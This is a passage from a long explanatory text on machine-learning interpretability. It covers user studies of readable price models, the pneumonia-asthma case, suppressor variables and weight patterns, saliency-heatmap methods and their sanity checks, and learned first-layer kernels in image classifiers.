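| Two inputs, coefficients hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, coefficients visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight inputs, coefficients hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
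| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

Seeing two coefficients cut the simulation error by more than a third, but participants who saw eight did worst of the four groups. Even an error of $132,000 is large, since anyone who did the multiplication would have come within $50,000 of the displayed figure. Most participants must have estimated by feel, using the coefficients as a rough guide.

Being better able to simulate the model did not lead people to follow it more closely. The researchers had predicted that the group with two visible coefficients would stay closer to the model than the group with eight hidden ones, but they found no significant difference (p = 0.5). The group with two visible coefficients reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this did not show in their estimates and disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment.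 On apartments with an average price of $1.2 million, having a model improved accuracy by roughly $90,000, while the choice of display changed it by at most $16,000.

### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

The third outcome was whether people would notice and correct a large error, which the last two apartments in the test were included to measure. Apartment 12, which the researchers made up, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-input formula prices it at $1,516,000, but would price it at $816,000 with one bathroom. The coefficient of $350,000 per bathroom describes how price varies with the number of bathrooms among apartments that were actually built and sold. Like the vacancy coefficient in Los Angeles, it is an association, and it is no guide to how much two more bathrooms would add to the price of a small apartment.

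The researchers expected people who could see the coefficients to notice that the model's price was too high. Instead, those people stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not see the coefficients (p = 0.003). The effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, or about $37,000. In the second experiment, 750 new participants saw all prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused the first group. The effect appeared again, at about a third of a standard deviation.

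Apartment 11 was a real 750-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, and the two-input model predicted $1,190,000. The groups' estimates did not differ significantly in their distance from the model's prediction, but those of participants who saw the coefficients were further from the true price. Participants with no model estimated the price more accurately than any group that had one.

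### Did the coefficients distract people?

In the third experiment, the effect on unusual apartments disappeared. The 999 participants included in the analysis first estimated all twelve prices without the model, then saw the model and revised their estimates. This let the researchers calculate a "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Someone who first estimates $1 million, is advised $1.4 million and revises to $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. The average was 0.64 with two visible coefficients and 0.60 with eight hidden ones, again not a significant difference.

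The planned comparison misses differences that appear when we pool the two groups that saw the coefficients and compare them with the two that didn't. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the coefficients followed the model less in the first experiment and more in the third. Both differences are small but statistically significant, so the effect of coefficients on reliance seems to depend on the procedure.

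Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had two explanations for the missing effect. One was information overload. A screen full of numbers draws attention away from the apartment, but people who have already priced it have already looked at it. The other was anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they can see. In the first two experiments, that number was the participant's own guess at the model's prediction. People who could simulate the model well would have seen a high number for apartment 12. People who couldn't see the coefficients guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout.

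A fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-input model, removed that anchor by dropping the guessing step. For the unusual apartments, half the participants also saw a warning that pointed out the strange combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account.

| Apartment (model's prediction) | Visible, no warning | Hidden, no warning | Visible, warning | Hidden, warning |
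|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft ($1.5 million) | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 3 bathrooms, 350 sq ft ($1.1 million) | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

People who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the wrong price when there was no warning, but with the warning, the difference was not significant for either apartment. So the effect occurs even without the anchor, and a short warning on the screen largely removes it.

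This is consistent with overload but doesn't establish it. In the warning, the researchers drew attention to the bathrooms and also told participants that the layout should change their answer. A participant who had already noticed the three bathrooms, and had accepted that each was worth $350,000, would have lowered their estimate too. If overload were the cause, eight coefficients should also do more harm than two, but the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of inputs on correcting these errors. Tracking where participants looked or asking them to think aloud could have separated the two explanations, but the researchers did neither.

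A small pilot for the third experiment gives some support to the second one. Participants who had worked with the two visible coefficients began to make first estimates close to the model's prediction before seeing it. The researchers suspect that these participants had learned the prices per bathroom and per square foot, which helps in estimating the price of an ordinary apartment but is harmful for apartment 12.

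### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The best-known argument for readable models comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. A less accurate method, which learned simple rules, produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

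The rule matched the data. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek help sooner.

Some invented numbers show why it would have been dangerous as guidance. Suppose that 6 in 100 asthma patients die with intensive care, that 11 in 100 other patients die with the usual care, and that 25 in 100 asthma patients would die if the hospital sent them home. A model that fits the records perfectly gives asthma patients a 6 per cent risk of death and ranks them as the safer group. A hospital that used this ranking to decide whom to send home would choose the asthma patients, raising their risk to 25 per cent. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not reveal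 the problem, because the asthma patients among them also received intensive care. The admission decision depends on what would happen if the treatment changed, which the records don't show.

The project team assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew how to fix that error, but they could not tell what other misleading patterns the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive care, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team therefore chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern, but as a single coefficient with a visible minus sign.

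Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of these patients with a more flexible kind of readable model. A generalised additive model replaces each coefficient with a curve:

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each f is a function of one input variable, so a reader can view it as a graph. In a linear model, every graph is a straight line. The version tested on patients had 46 such terms and ten more for pairs of inputs. Given one test patient who died and one who survived, it assigned a higher risk to the patient who died about 85.8 per cent of the time, compared with 84.3 per cent for logistic regression and 84.6 per cent for random forests, which average many decision trees.

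The asthma pattern showed up again, along with two others that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. An odd shape in the heart rate graph led them to discover that the records had no values between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal heart rate as 0.

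An expert can delete or redraw a suspect term and leave the rest of the model alone. This is safer than removing asthma from the data and refitting, because the new model could attribute part of asthma's effect to correlated inputs such as wheezing, as happens with any omitted variable. But somebody has to decide how much asthma raises the risk of a patient who stays at home when redrawing the term, because the records contain too few such patients to determine it.

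### Checking a model and using one

Anyone could question the asthma rule, even without medical training, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-hand account of the project. The doctors explained the rule using their knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma patients, which was not among the 46 input variables. Without that knowledge, the team could not have told a real protective effect from an effect of treatment.

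The apartment participants had no comparable knowledge of how the sales data arose. They also had to estimate one price after another with the coefficients on display, while the doctors were asked about a single rule, away from any patient, and had time to think. The researchers in the apartment study did something closer to what the doctors did. They picked apartment 11 from the sales data and made up apartment 12 after seeing from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they give this kind of debugging as a reason to want readable models. For everyday use, they suggest hiding the coefficients until someone asks for them and warning people about unusual cases.

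The two bodies of work are compatible, but the apartment evidence is stronger. It comes from randomised groups, and the main effect appeared in three of four experiments. The pneumonia case has no comparison group, and nobody counted the misleading patterns that the doctors accepted. Even data scientists over-trusted and misused two interpretability tools, one of which displays additive models, in a study by Kaur and colleagues that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite.

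The apartment experiments also tested only lay people in short online sessions, with one kind of model, one neighbourhood and one screen layout. The eight-input model's negative coefficient for total rooms may have affected the results. It was correct, given that total rooms correlates with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, but participants may have taken it for a mistake.

A more recent experiment extends part of the result to additive models. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) had 280 people predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time, and showed some of them graphs of the model's six curves. Seeing the graphs did not significantly increase the share who chose to rely on the model, but letting people adjust its predictions did. Only 180 participants faced that choice, so the study could easily have missed a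 modest benefit. It also did not include deliberately misleading cases like apartment 12, so it did not test whether curves distract people as coefficients seem to.

There is less evidence from property professionals. *Comparables XAI* (2026) reports interviews with five who had an average of six years' valuation experience. Its method explains a predicted house price through similar properties and step-by-step adjustments, the way valuers already work. All five were willing to try AI tools and wanted explanations, though one distrusted the hypothetical in-between properties because they have no market price. The interviews show what these professionals want, but testing whether they would catch an overpriced apartment would require an experiment.

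Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that additive models often learn shapes too irregular for practitioners to check against what they know. The pneumonia model's curve for age has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, and that the second could reflect how doctors treat the very old or be an artefact of the fitting. To make the shapes easier to check, Koike restricts the model to smooth, single-peaked ones over pairs of inputs. On six datasets, the restricted model predicted about as well as standard additive models.

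## Two input variables, one uninformative: weights, patterns and image heatmaps

A coefficient can be large, precisely estimated and essential to a model's accuracy even when its input variable has no relation to the outcome. Two input variables are enough to show this. Let

x₁ = y + d  and  x₂ = d

where y is the outcome and d is noise. The two are independent, both average zero, and their variances are 1 and 4. So x₁ is a noisy measurement of y, and x₂ measures only the noise.

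If x₁ is the only input, the least-squares slope is Cov(x₁, y)/Var(x₁) = 1/5. The predictions 0.2x₁ have a variance of 0.04 × 5 = 0.2, so x₁ explains 20 per cent of the variance of y. If x₂ is the only input, the slope is zero and the model explains nothing. With both inputs, the model can subtract the noise, because x₁ − x₂ = y + d − d = y. Least squares finds this solution. Write Σ for the covariance matrix of the inputs and c for their covariances with y:

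```
Σ =  5  4      c =  1
     4  4           0
```

The weights are w = Σ⁻¹c = (1, −1), and they recover y exactly. We call them extraction weights because they extract the outcome from the inputs. The input x₂ is unrelated to y, but its weight is as large in magnitude as that of x₁. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

The weight on x₂ is correct. Suppose x₁ is 4. If x₂ is 3, then y must be 1, and if x₂ is 1, then y must be 3. Among cases with the same x₁, a higher x₂ goes with a lower y, although x₂ and y are unrelated across all cases. (Leaving x₂ out changes the coefficient of x₁ from 1 to 0.2, an example of omitted-variable bias.) More data would not change the weights, and rescaling the inputs still leaves a large weight on x₂. If x₂ recorded the noise at a tenth of its strength, its weight would be −10. Dividing each input by its standard deviation gives weights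 of 2.24 and −2.

To see which input carries the outcome, we can ask how each input changes when the model's output changes. The answer is the pattern, the covariance of each input with the output ŷ, divided by the variance of the output:

a = Σw / Var(ŷ)

Here the variance of the output is 1, and

Σw = (5 × 1 − 4 × 1, 4 × 1 − 4 × 1) = (1, 0)

When the output rises by 1, on average x₁ rises by 1 and x₂ does not change, so the pattern's entry for x₂, the uninformative input, is zero.

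### Brain recordings

In the neuroscience example from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), channel x₁ records a brain signal together with a strong disturbance such as the heartbeat, and channel x₂ records only the disturbance. Researchers often train a classifier on many such channels to tell two mental states apart, and then treat the channels with large weights as the places where the brain distinguishes the two states. A surgeon who relied on these weights could cut in the wrong place. But engineers building a brain-computer interface to help a paralysed patient communicate need the extraction weights, because the device only has to recover the signal.

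In another of their examples, the uninformative channel gets the larger weight. The two classes differ only in the average of channel 1, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. Channel 1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and channel 2 has 0.04. The best linear combination of the two has a correlation of 0.92 and gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Both weights are positive, so the sign of a weight does not reliably show whether it cancels noise.

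Neuroscientists still use the correction. In *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, Yadav, Romero and colleagues (2026) recorded the magnetic fields of 28 people's brains while they chose between familiar pictures and new ones whose chance of reward they didn't yet know. The researchers used a classifier to distinguish exploratory choices from safe ones, based on the activity estimated across the whole cortex at each moment. They converted its weights into patterns before comparing regions, because a classifier may put weight on a region with no relevant signal to cancel noise shared with another region. They report that activity in the lateral frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, shifted towards exploration hundreds of milliseconds before the choice.

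Patterns also tend to be more stable than weights. In *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health*, Chen, Tam and colleagues (2022) predicted test scores from brain connectivity in 1,858 children and found that patterns agreed better than weights across regression methods. This may be because models that make nearly the same predictions have nearly the same pattern, even when their weights differ. For example, the collinear inputs A and B have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. The formulas A + B, 2A and 2B have very different coefficients, but the covariances of A and B with their outputs are (1.99, 1.99), (2, 1.98) and (1.98, 2).

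The zero for x₂ depends on choosing the weights for accuracy alone, as ordinary least squares does. Many researchers, including Yadav and colleagues, penalise large weights to avoid overfitting. If we add w₁² + w₂² to the average squared error in the two-variable example, the weights shrink to 0.36 and −0.29. The output still contains some of d, so it varies with x₂. Σw becomes (0.64, 0.29), which gives the uninformative input almost half the score of the informative one.

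### How heatmaps score a pixel

An image classifier has tens of thousands of inputs, so researchers usually score each pixel for its part in one prediction and show the scores as a picture, called a heatmap. The simplest kind, the gradient heatmap, shows how much a slight change in each pixel would change the classifier's score for a class, such as "cat". A common variant multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value.

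Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the class score backwards through the network. Each unit divides the amount it receives among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its weighted sum, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. There are several versions of this rule. Integrated gradients compares the image with a baseline, often a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the image and multiplies this average by the difference between the image and the baseline.

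LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs no access to the network's weights. It makes many altered copies of the image, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more influence to copies that are closer to the original. The coefficients of this linear model are the scores. Shapley values can also serve as heatmaps, whether the hidden inputs are filled in independently of the known ones or based on them.

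We can apply all these methods to the two-variable model ŷ = x₁ − x₂. If y = 1 and d = 3, then x₁ = 4, x₂ = 3 and the prediction is 1. The baseline is zero, and for the last kind of Shapley value we also assume that y and d are normally distributed.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 4 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | −3 |
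| LIME | about 1 | about −1 |
| Shapley values, hidden inputs filled in independently | 4 | −3 |
| Shapley values, hidden inputs filled in from the known ones | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

Only the pattern gives x₂ a value of zero. Kindermans and colleagues proved that the gradient and relevance propagation do not. The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so any method that reduces to the gradient gives x₂ its weight. Relevance propagation reduces to weight times input. The score of 4 for x₁ is 1 from the signal plus 3 from the noise, and the score of −3 for x₂ cancels that noise in the total. But the heatmap shows the two scores separately, so the noise appears twice. Kindermans and colleagues think this is why such heatmaps look grainy.

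The analysis also shows that the noise largely determines the direction of the weights. To cancel the noise, the weights must satisfy w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ = 0, where d₁ and d₂ are the amounts of noise in the two inputs. If x₂ were 2d instead of d, the weights would change to (1, −0.5), even though the signal would still be in the same input. We therefore can't tell from the weights alone which input contains the signal.

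*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) extends the proofs to LIME, Shapley values, integrated gradients and several other methods. It uses a two-class version of the example in which the noise in the two inputs has an adjustable correlation, and derives the best possible classifier and a formula for each method's scores. Most methods give x₂ a nonzero score whenever the correlation is not zero. Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the inputs that would alter the decision, have the same problem. In our example, the smallest change that brings the prediction from 1 to 0 moves the inputs from (4, 3) to (3.5, 3.5), so half of the recommended change is to a variable unrelated to the outcome.

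A few methods besides the pattern gave x₂ exactly zero. One plots the model's average output over cases with the same value of an input. For x₂ this average is always zero, because the output is y and x₂ contains no information about y. The successful methods all use the correlations in the training data, but this is not sufficient. The second kind of Shapley value also uses them, and it still gives x₂ a nonzero score because x₂ adds information once x₁ is known.

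These proofs cover two inputs. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) ran a test on images of 8 by 8 pixels, with the signal in the upper left and lower left corners and a strong disturbance in the upper left and upper right. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images each and trained linear classifiers, which were almost perfectly accurate when the signal was strongest. LIME and relevance propagation, among others, still highlighted the upper right corner, which contained no signal. Relevance propagation scored this corner higher than the lower left, which contained the signal without the disturbance. The pattern correctly identified the two corners that contained the signal.

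### Weights in a deep network

Deep networks may not need to cancel much noise of this kind. If they don't, the linear examples would matter little for them. Kindermans and colleagues tested whether they do using VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by three layers in which every unit receives all the activations from the previous layer.

Their test checks whether a proposed direction captures everything in a unit's inputs that varies with its output. They subtract the part of the inputs that lies along this direction, scaled to match the output, and measure how well a linear model can still predict the output from the remainder. In the two-variable example, using the weights as the direction removes (0.5y, −0.5y) and leaves 0.5y + d in both inputs, which has a correlation of 0.24 with y. Using the pattern removes (y, 0) and leaves (d, d), which has a correlation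 of zero. They define the quality of a direction as 1 minus the highest correlation between the output and a linear model's prediction from the remainder, so the weights score 0.76 and the pattern scores 1.

The researchers estimated patterns for the units of VGG-16 from half of the training images and measured their quality on 50,000 other images. In the first layer, the weights captured some of the relevant variation, which suggests that weights and patterns are similar there. In the higher layers, the weights did little better than random directions, while the patterns did much better throughout. The patterns had an advantage because the researchers derived them from the same measure of quality. Neither the weights nor the random directions had this advantage, so their similar results are good evidence that weights in deep layers mostly serve to cancel irrelevant variation. The weights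 still describe the calculation that a unit performs, but they don't show what the unit's inputs look like when it responds strongly.

Kindermans and colleagues used the patterns in two heatmap methods. PatternNet follows the same backward path as the gradient but replaces the weights with patterns, and PatternAttribution replaces them with weights multiplied by patterns. Because the ReLU discards negative values, they estimated one pattern for when a unit's weighted sum is positive and another for when it isn't.

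In a second experiment, they divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and blanked out the patches one after another, starting with those that a heatmap scored highest. A better heatmap should make the network's confidence fall faster. The two-part pattern did best by a wide margin. The ordinary linear pattern gives the right answer for a linear model, but in this deep network it did worse than the weights and beat only a random order.

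### Scrambling the weights

An edge detector can highlight the bird in a photograph without any trained model, so a heatmap that highlights the bird may not depend on what a network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a simple test of whether it does. The test replaces the learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and continuing down to the first layer, and recomputes the heatmap at each stage. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its heatmap should look different from the original.

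Some methods produced heatmaps that barely changed even after every weight in Inception v3, a large image classifier, was randomized. One was Guided Backprop, which is popular for its crisp heatmaps. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes backwards through a ReLU. Another was Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop heatmap by a coarser map from the last convolutional layer. The coarser map alone, called GradCAM, did change, as did the plain gradient. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Nie and colleagues, which found that Guided Backprop partly reconstructs the input image.

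In another version of the test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, because there is no real relationship between images and labels to learn. When they used Guided Backprop on this network with an image of a handwritten zero, the heatmap still showed positive scores for most of the digit.

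With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of the bird remained visible after many layers had random weights. The ranking of the pixels also stayed similar if we ignore the signs of the scores, but with the signs included, the correlation with the original heatmap fell to zero almost immediately. The outline remained because both methods multiply the gradients by the pixel values (or by their difference from the baseline). In an image of a digit on a black background, every product in the background is zero, so even random gradients produce a picture of the digit filled with noise.

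Whether these two methods pass therefore depends on how we measure similarity, and later work has disagreed about what the test shows. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test with eight methods and found that every method that leaves the gradient unmodified in the backward pass was sensitive to random weights. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation was near zero as soon as the last layer was random. The paper adds that the result depends on how the random weights were drawn, and suggests that randomisation may simply make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, a heatmap could change a lot even if it never reflected anything useful about the trained network.

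Other researchers have designed methods to pass the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) confirmed that the bird remains visible in heatmaps from relevance propagation after several blocks of layers are randomized, and presented a modified version in which much of the outline disappears after the same randomization. This removes one known defect, but a heatmap that changes when the weights change can still be misleading.

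The two-variable model shows that a method can pass the randomisation test and still score an uninformative variable. Its gradient is the list of weights, so it changes completely when we replace (1, −1) with random numbers, but it gives x₂ a nonzero score. Haufe and colleagues (2026) class the test with the "faithfulness" measures that researchers use to judge heatmaps, most of which remove or shuffle an input and record how much worse the model's predictions become. Such measures favour methods that score suppressor variables. Shuffling x₂ among the cases raises the average squared error from 0 to 8, and shuffling x₁ raises it to 10, so by this standard x₂ is nearly as important as x₁. Failing the randomisation test is still serious, because we cannot learn what the training achieved from a heatmap that is the same for a trained and an untrained network.

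### Should a score imply an association?

Haufe and colleagues argue that researchers have been testing heatmaps without first defining what makes one correct. They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it marks an input as important only when that input, taken alone, is statistically associated with the outcome. Nearly all the methods in the table lack this property, because they mark x₂ as important even though it has no such association.

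The argument is based on how people use the scores. A doctor who sees that a model relies on a certain input compares this with medical knowledge to decide whether to trust the model. A scientist looks for new associations, and others look for something they can change to improve the outcome. Each of these uses assumes that a high score indicates an association. In one of the paper's examples, the risk of a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model uses age to adjust the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees a high score for age might conclude that age affects the disease, or might reject a good model because they know age is irrelevant.

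The error can do harm when the input is a protected attribute such as sex or race. Suppose y is a job applicant's ability, x₁ is a test score, and d is an unfair advantage of +2 or −2 points that depends on the applicant's group, which x₂ records. The model x₁ − x₂ subtracts the advantage, so its output is unrelated to group. If an auditor sees the weight on x₂, suspects discrimination and has the variable removed, the model becomes 0.2x₁, and its output has a correlation of 0.89 with group membership.

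A good reply is that a heatmap can legitimately describe the function alone, and x₂ does matter to the function. If somebody unplugs the second electrode in the brain recording, so that x₂ is always zero, the output becomes y + d. The average squared error is then 4, four times what it would be if the model always predicted zero. An engineer who wants to know which sensors the system depends on needs to know about x₂, and the pattern would leave it out.

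Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of every input a model uses, for example to remove the unused ones. In their image benchmark, Wilming and colleagues also agree that knowing an input's influence on the output can help with debugging. But they object that this influence is hard to interpret without the data. In normal use the two channels do not vary independently. Changing x₂ alone by hand changes the output, but a stronger heartbeat raises x₁ and x₂ by the same amount and leaves the output unchanged.

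The reply convinces me that the gradient for x₂ is correct, but it is a weak defence of how people use heatmaps. A doctor looking at a highlighted region of a scan usually wants to know whether that region contains evidence of disease, and the gradient does not show this.

The proposed property applies to one input at a time, but sometimes only a combination of inputs is informative. Suppose the outcome is positive when two inputs have the same sign and negative otherwise, and each sign is equally likely. Neither input alone is associated with the outcome, so a method with this property cannot mark either one as important, although together they determine the outcome completely. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with photographs. Objects of every class can appear anywhere in the frame, so a single pixel may have almost the same distribution for cats as for dogs. The property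 is also easy to satisfy, because a method that scores every input as zero has it. Haufe and colleagues present it as necessary for the uses they discuss, but do not claim that it is sufficient.

### What a pattern leaves out

The pattern gives x₂ no score because it describes the data rather than the function. For ordinary least squares, it describes only the data. Since w = Σ⁻¹c, multiplying w by Σ gives c, the covariances of the inputs with the outcome, which we could calculate without fitting a model.

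In the example of the four schoolchildren, the model −10 + 5 × age + 0 × shoe size ignores shoe size. Its pattern is 0.2 for age and 0.3 for shoe size, which means that children whose predicted score is one point higher are on average 0.2 years older and wear shoes 0.3 sizes larger. The pattern satisfies the statistical association property, because shoe size is associated with reading scores. But anyone who read the pattern as a description of the model would think the model used shoe size more than age. So the pattern protects against suppressor variables, but not against inputs that are associated with the outcome for some other reason.

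A pattern also loses information that lies only in combinations of inputs. In the example with the two signs, the covariance of each input with the correct output is zero, so the pattern is (0, 0). Because covariances are averages over many cases, a pattern may also give little information about a single image. In the 8-by-8 benchmark, PatternNet and PatternAttribution had the best scores for single images, but their heatmaps closely matched the average over all images and barely resembled the image they were supposed to explain. This did no harm in the benchmark because the signal was always in the same corners, but it would be a problem in photographs, where the cat may be on the left or on the right.

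### Patterns for one image at a time

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, tried to apply the same correction to explanations of individual predictions by non-linear models. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with a linear approximation of the model around one input, usually from LIME. It then calculates how each input variable covaries with the approximation's output across real training examples, giving more influence to examples that resemble the input. The result is a pattern for the data near that input.

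They demonstrate it on a model with a suppressor variable and a combination of signs. Let s₁, s₂ and d be independent, and let

x₁ = s₁ + d,  x₂ = s₂ − d,  x₃ = d

The outcome is the sign of s₁s₂, and the model can recover this product as (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). Its gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). At a point where s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, this is (1, 2, 1), so x₃ gets the same score as x₁ although it contains only noise. Multiplying by the covariance matrix of the inputs gives (1, 2, 0) if s₁ and s₂ have variance 1, whatever the variance of d. Here PatternLocal does something that a single pattern for all the data could not do, since x₁ and x₂ have no overall covariance with the outcome. (By the letter of the statistical association property, neither of them should get a score either.)

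Gjølbye and colleagues derive the zero score for x₃ for a neighbourhood of any width, but they use the covariances of the whole dataset. In a small round neighbourhood, the inputs are much less correlated, so the pattern moves back towards the gradient, which gives x₃ a nonzero score. The neighbourhood has to be narrow enough for a linear approximation to work and wide enough to contain the correlations that identify the noise.

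For their main test, the researchers used 40,000 artificial 64-by-64-pixel images of simple block shapes on a noisy background. The shapes determined the class, so they knew which pixels were informative. In half of the conditions they smoothed the noise, which made background pixels suppressor variables by correlating them with pixels inside the shapes. They measured how far the heatmap's scores would have to move across the image to match the true shape, and how much of the total score lay outside that shape.

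PatternLocal clearly beat all the other methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes. It also did so when the shapes could move and rotate, as long as the noise was not smoothed. With moving shapes and smoothed noise, two simple edge detectors equalled or beat it, but it still did much better than all the other methods, including LIME and integrated gradients. The edge detectors do not use the model; they succeed because the shapes have sharp edges. On brain scans with artificial lesions that lacked clear edges, the detectors failed, and PatternLocal's heatmaps matched the lesions better than LIME's in the examples shown.

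Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings by comparing its heatmaps with the true shapes on a separate set of images. This makes the comparison fair, but someone with a real medical scan has no true shapes to tune on and may get worse results. PatternLocal also needs training examples similar to the image being explained, and it works best when each position corresponds to the same thing in every image. Brain scans can be aligned this way, unlike ordinary photographs. The researchers advise treating even their own heatmaps as suggestive.

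## First-layer kernels and synthesised images: looking at what units respond to

A heatmap explains one prediction, so researchers need other methods to learn what a unit responds to across all images. In the first layer, the simplest is to display the weights as a picture. AlexNet's first-layer kernels have separate weights for red, green and blue, so each kernel has the same format as a tiny colour photograph. Researchers rescale the weights before displaying them because weights can be negative but brightness can't, and zero usually becomes mid-grey.

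*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) introduced the network and showed its kernels this way. Many have light and dark stripes at some angle, fading towards the border of the grid. Others are blurry patches of one colour next to another. The network learned these shapes from random starting weights, through training that rewarded only correct class labels.

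Pictures of first-layer kernels are easy to interpret because the kernels multiply pixels directly. A bright pixel under a light stripe raises the unit's sum, and a bright pixel under a dark stripe lowers it. As with any weighted sum, the input of a given norm that produces the largest sum is proportional to the weights, so a picture of the kernel also shows the patch the unit responds to most.

Looking at kernels as pictures stops working in the second layer. With 192 kernels of 64 sheets each, there are 12,288 small pictures. A bright square on sheet 17 means that the unit's sum goes up when first-layer unit 17 is active at that position. To make sense of the whole kernel, we have to know what all 64 first-layer units respond to and allow for the ReLU and pooling steps in between, which gets harder with each further layer.

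### Why the kernels show edges

One intuition is that making a whole photograph slightly brighter doesn't turn a cat into a lorry, but changing the outlines in it might. A good classifier's output should therefore depend more on differences between neighbouring pixels than on their average. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues turned an idea of this kind into a formula in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), for networks in which every unit receives all the inputs. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, extended it to convolutional layers:

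WᵀW ∝ Σ g gᵀ

W is a matrix with one kernel per row. The vector g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to one patch of the layer's input, and the sum runs over all patches of all training images. The outer product g gᵀ is a table containing each entry of g multiplied by each entry of g. The hypothesis is that, after training, the table built from the kernels is proportional to the table built from the gradients.

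Take patches of only two pixels, left and right. Suppose that in one image the output rises when the right pixel gets brighter and the left one darker, so g = (−1, 1), and that in another image the opposite holds, so g = (1, −1). The average gradient is zero, which would suggest that the patch doesn't matter. The outer products don't cancel, because both are

```
 1  -1
-1   1
```

If a layer's only kernel is (−1, 1), a small edge detector, its WᵀW is exactly this table. The general proposal is that training amplifies the changes in a patch that most affect the output, whether they raise or lower it.

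Beaglehole and colleagues computed both tables for AlexNet and for all the standard classifiers in two later families of networks, VGG and ResNet. The correlation between the entries of the two tables was above 0.9 in most cases, including every convolutional layer of AlexNet. It was lower before training.

Algebra guarantees some of this agreement. The output depends on a patch only through the units' sums, so g = Wᵀh, where h is the gradient with respect to those sums. The right-hand side of the formula is therefore Wᵀ(Σ h hᵀ)W, which already contains the kernels. The two sides match exactly if Σ h hᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that the output is equally sensitive to every unit and these sensitivities are uncorrelated. So the surprising part of the result is the correlation's increase during training, rather than its final size.

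The formula also doesn't determine the individual kernels. The pair (1, 0) and (0, 1), which copies the two pixels, has the same WᵀW as the pair (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which computes a scaled average and an edge. The table describes what the layer as a whole is sensitive to. If one edge-like direction dominates it, the kernels must have large components in that direction, but the table doesn't determine which unit has which kernel.

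More convincing evidence comes from an experiment that produced edge detectors without a neural network. Beaglehole and colleagues used a kernel machine, a method that predicts from the similarity between a new image and the training images. (The "kernel" here is the similarity formula, not a convolution kernel.) They fitted the machine, computed the table of gradients over patches, used it to transform the patches, and refitted the machine, repeating this cycle several times. When they did this with photographs of house numbers, the main directions in the table looked like edge detectors. The same table picked out edges in much larger photographs of quite different objects.

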